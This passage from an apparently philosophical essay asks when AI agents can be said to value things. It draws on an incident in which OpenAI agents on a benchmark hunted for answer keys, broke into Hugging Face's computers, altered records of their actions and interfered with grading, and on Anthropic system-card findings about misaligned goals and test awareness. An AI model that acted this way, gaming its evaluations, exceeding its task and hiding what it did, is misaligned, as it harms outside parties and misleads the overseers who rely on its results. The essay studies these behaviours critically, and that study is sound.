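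Someone who speaks only of quasi-desires can accept both accounts, because nearly all the agents behaved as if they wanted both things. The difficult part of the claim is therefore "rather than stealing answer keys", because it requires an interpretation of how strongly the agents wanted each thing, as well as what they wanted.

None of this shows that the agents valued anything. Their interest in the scorer was a means to a passing score, a goal that came from the task. That interest could be a value if it also appeared in other tasks and lasted when nobody was keeping score, but the evidence covers a single benchmark and less than a week. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern and how it arose in training. Those questions correspond to two marks of valuing, stability and the right history.

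### How developers word such claims

Developers make similar claims about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it included a welfare assessment in the system card, the document that describes a model and the developer's tests of it. Skorburg, in *Philosophers and Anthropic's Claude*, quotes the assessment's overview, which begins with the finding that Claude has "consistent behavioral preferences". The evidence was that, across several kinds of experiment, Claude avoided activities that could contribute to harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical conversations. The phrase implies only that the preferences are stable and influence Claude's choices, so people on every side could accept it, including someone who thinks that Claude has only quasi-desires.

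Two other phrases in the overview commit Anthropic to more. Anthropic calls Claude's aversion to harm "robust", citing evidence that Claude avoided harmful tasks, tended to end harmful conversations, expressed apparent distress, and reported that it preferred not to cause harm. Combining different signs in this way fits the cluster view. Anthropic also writes that Claude "shows signs of valuing" autonomy. This most naturally means that the behavior is evidence of something further, as List thinks the success of the intentional stance is evidence of agency. An interpretationist could also accept the phrase, but would take the signs to be part of the pattern that constitutes valuing.

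When two copies of Claude talked to each other, they drifted toward gratitude and joyful spiritual language. In the card, Anthropic calls this an "attractor state", a term from mathematics for a state that a system approaches from many starting points, as a swinging pendulum eventually comes to rest at the bottom. The term doesn't imply wanting, though Anthropic could have written that Claude prefers spiritual conversation. Wang and colleagues found that models almost always choose questions that lead to the kind of text they produce when left alone, so the drift might also count as a preference if researchers tested it by giving Claude choices.

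Anthropic's risk reports are about danger rather than welfare, and they usually use the term "goals". In 2025, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 did not have "consistent, coherent dangerous goals". A heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". Anthropic also did not believe that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had "dangerous coherent goals", but it had observed a "willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks".

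These reports contrast goals that hold together across situations with tendencies that particular situations trigger. Coherence is a feature of a pattern and comes in degrees, so this wording fits interpretationism or the cluster view best, although a heading that begins with "No" suggests a yes-or-no question. The evidence is more mixed. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists simulated scenarios, studies of the model's inner workings, monitoring of its use, and outside testing. Only the studies of inner workings would directly address a cutoff that depends on inner states. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. Anthropic needs this claim on any of the views, because even an interpretationist can think that a model behaves well in every test and badly elsewhere.

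A developer can correctly deny that a model has "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" if the goals fail any one of those three conditions. That denial can leave out harmful behavior. OpenAI's agents had the ordinary goal of passing an evaluation, and the harm came from what they were prepared to do to reach it. A developer could truthfully write that a model like these agents had no dangerous coherent goals even while it was breaking into another company's computers.

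Anthropic calls a model "reckless" when it ignores explicit or commonsense safety constraints, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the concerns about Mythos Preview. The main concern was dangerous, destructive or deceptive action in pursuit of a goal set by the user. OpenAI calls the main model in the Hugging Face incident a "highly-persistent internal model", a name that Wijk and colleagues adopt. Both terms describe how a model pursues goals without specifying which goals it has. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness is similar in this respect.

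Other recent system cards mostly list behaviors. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is better at following its constitution (the company's statement of how its models should behave), resisting misuse and avoiding risky behavior that nobody requested, but does slightly worse when the operator's instructions are harmful. It compares Claude Mythos 5 with an earlier model "in tests of its behavior". These statements hardly depend on any theory of valuing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties", which doesn't depend on such a theory either but is too vague to check without the detailed results.

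The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 comes closer to a cutoff based on inner states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test, and had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the state is connected to a concrete choice. Fodor similarly distinguished having a representation from having one that plays a certain role. The scale covers only the recognition of tests, but developers could use the same method to look for desires.

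### Reading a value into a tic

A habit can be mistaken for a value. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective", and some ended their own runs to gather information for the others. This may not mean that they valued one another, because a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. They may have treated requests on the message board as instructions, the way they would in an ordinary task with several agents. Some agents also gave up little by ending their runs. One with a large budget left agreed to do so after reasoning that its own chances were probably close to zero.

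The two explanations predict different behavior. If the agents valued one another, they should help without being asked and protect each other from threats, such as a developer's decision to shut one of them down. Agents that only had a habit of cooperating on shared work should cooperate mainly in situations that resemble it. The agents often shared discoveries that nobody had assigned them to find and that did not help with their own tasks, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the second explanation. But a habit of sharing would also produce this behavior, and assuming that the agents were loyal to one another would mean predicting far more than the evidence supports.

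The same mistake can be worse when the supposed value is a good one. A developer who mistakes a harmless habit for a sinister value will waste time looking for further signs of it, but one who mistakes a trained reflex for a concern about harm may give the model work where nothing triggers the reflex. For example, a model might refuse any request that contains the word "poison" but help to contaminate a water supply when the request names the chemicals instead.

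Interpretationists can guard against this error by requiring that an attribution predict something new, and cluster theorists by testing several marks before they speak of a value. *Model Welfare*, a summary of Anthropic's welfare research, lists three signals that gave slightly more confidence in the evidence about Mythos Preview: its answers were less formulaic, it was harder to nudge into changing them, and its stated preferences correlated with readings from probes for emotion concepts. None of these rules out a habit, but a habit of using certain words would be less likely to produce all three.

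### Dismissing a disposition that matters

A tendency can matter even if it is not a real value. Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion even if the agents had no consciousness, emotions, or goals beyond the task. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabeled data. Developers need to know when models will do these things, and can investigate that without first deciding whether the models value anything.

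No theory of valuing implies that a mere regularity is harmless. Searle could deny that the agents wanted anything and still think they should be kept away from other people's computers. Anyone who assumes a regularity is harmless because it isn't a real desire is using a test for valuing as a test for danger. Cutoff theorists are probably the most likely to make this mistake, because a line between real desires and imitations can seem to separate what deserves attention from what doesn't.

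Good dispositions can get dismissed in the same way. The agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and this rarely stopped them, but their ethical remarks were not always empty. One agent refused to take part. Another, which had made important discoveries for the attack, vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. Whatever produced the veto was too weak or too narrow to count as respect for other people's property, but it did guide action, and a developer might be able to strengthen it.

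Whether a disposition is a value still matters for predicting how often it will appear in unfamiliar situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks a harmful tendency has a 30 percent chance of being a value, which would appear in 20 percent of those situations, and a 70 percent chance of being a habit, which would appear in 2 percent. The expected rate is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074, or 7.4 percent. If the developer plans for 2 percent because the tendency is probably a habit, the estimate will be almost four times too low. This mistake is easy to make because "probably not a value" sounds like a reason to ignore the chance that it is one.

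### When a preference does not motivate effort

A more specific version of this error is to infer that a preference is no safety concern because it does not make a model try harder. A developer might infer this from Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models wrote no better when a preferred outcome was at stake.

The inference is somewhat persuasive, because an agent that pursues an outcome through a long plan has to keep working when it meets obstacles. If a model's ranking of nationalities does not even lead it to write a better essay, the ranking is unlikely to sustain a secret plan to benefit one country. That makes the ranking less worrying as a motive for scheming, at least in the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested.

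But a preference can do harm without motivating effort. When a model chooses between two equally easy options, even a weak preference can determine which one it picks. Slama and colleagues found that preferences strongly predicted advice even though they had little effect on accuracy, and Betley and colleagues found that preferences could distort an estimate. If a preference changed the outcome of 1 percent of a model's million purchases, it would affect 10,000 of them, even if none showed a plan or extra effort.

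Effort can also come from something other than a preference about outcomes in the world. OpenAI's agents worked for days on cheating, mainly to complete a task. Testing a model with a promise to fund a charity cannot show how far it will go to finish its assignment. The null result is therefore good evidence about one preference and one route to harm, but much weaker evidence about whether the model is safe.

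### What "good values" promises

Companies and governments that rely on a model would like to hear that it has good values. How much this should reassure them depends on which view the speaker holds.

On the cluster view, "the model wants this" means that the model has enough of the marks of a value. For honesty, these include favoring it across many wordings of a question, acting honestly when this is inconvenient, and changing behavior for good reasons. The marks seem to be only loosely connected in models, so a developer who has tested only a model's answers should not promise much about its actions. On the degree view, the statement must also specify how strongly the model holds the value, because a model could value honesty slightly and still lie whenever a task is difficult.

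When a cutoff theorist says "the model wants this," how much the claim implies about the model's behavior depends on her condition for having values. If the condition is an inner representation that guides choices, meeting it gives some reason to expect honest behavior in untested situations. If the condition is consciousness, meeting it gives very little reason to expect this, since conscious people with bad values are common. A person could also think that a model has no values because it isn't conscious, and still trust it completely with her accounts.

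For an interpretationist, "this model has good values" implies that people who expect the model to act like a decent agent will usually be right, in new situations as well as familiar ones. "This model has good quasi-values", with "quasi" meaning what it does in "quasi-desires", implies the same if the interpretation has to predict new behavior. If the interpretation only has to fit behavior that researchers have already observed, the claim implies nothing about what the model will do in the future.

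On every view except one that looks only to consciousness, the promise is in doubt if the model behaves well because it recognizes a test. In Anthropic's automated audits, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for test awareness in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about in which direction, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behavior. The audits may still be a good guide if it only makes the model more careful about ambiguous requests, but they could be badly misleading if it turns dishonest behavior into honest behavior.

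Reporting which marks researchers tested, and in which settings, is often more useful than making a statement about values. For the Hugging Face incident, the report might state that in 100 transcripts from one benchmark, most agents mentioned wanting information about the scorer, that some gave up the search when it no longer seemed useful, and that nobody tested what they would have done after learning how the scorer really worked. With that information, a company deciding whether to let a similar model run its own evaluations could, for example, remove impossible tasks, tell agents truthfully how it will score them, and check whether the cheating stops. The statement "The model wants to learn about scorers" suggests none of these steps and may lead readers to expect a lasting curiosity that nobody has found.

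But relying on a list of past behavior also has a drawback, because the list leaves out methods the system hasn't tried yet. The agents tried to cheat by replacing the programs they had to attack, altering records of what they had done, and interfering with the grading. When one approach failed, they looked for another. Someone who understood that they wanted a passing score would have expected them to try methods that weren't on the list. "Wants" is the better word when a system keeps finding new routes to the same result.
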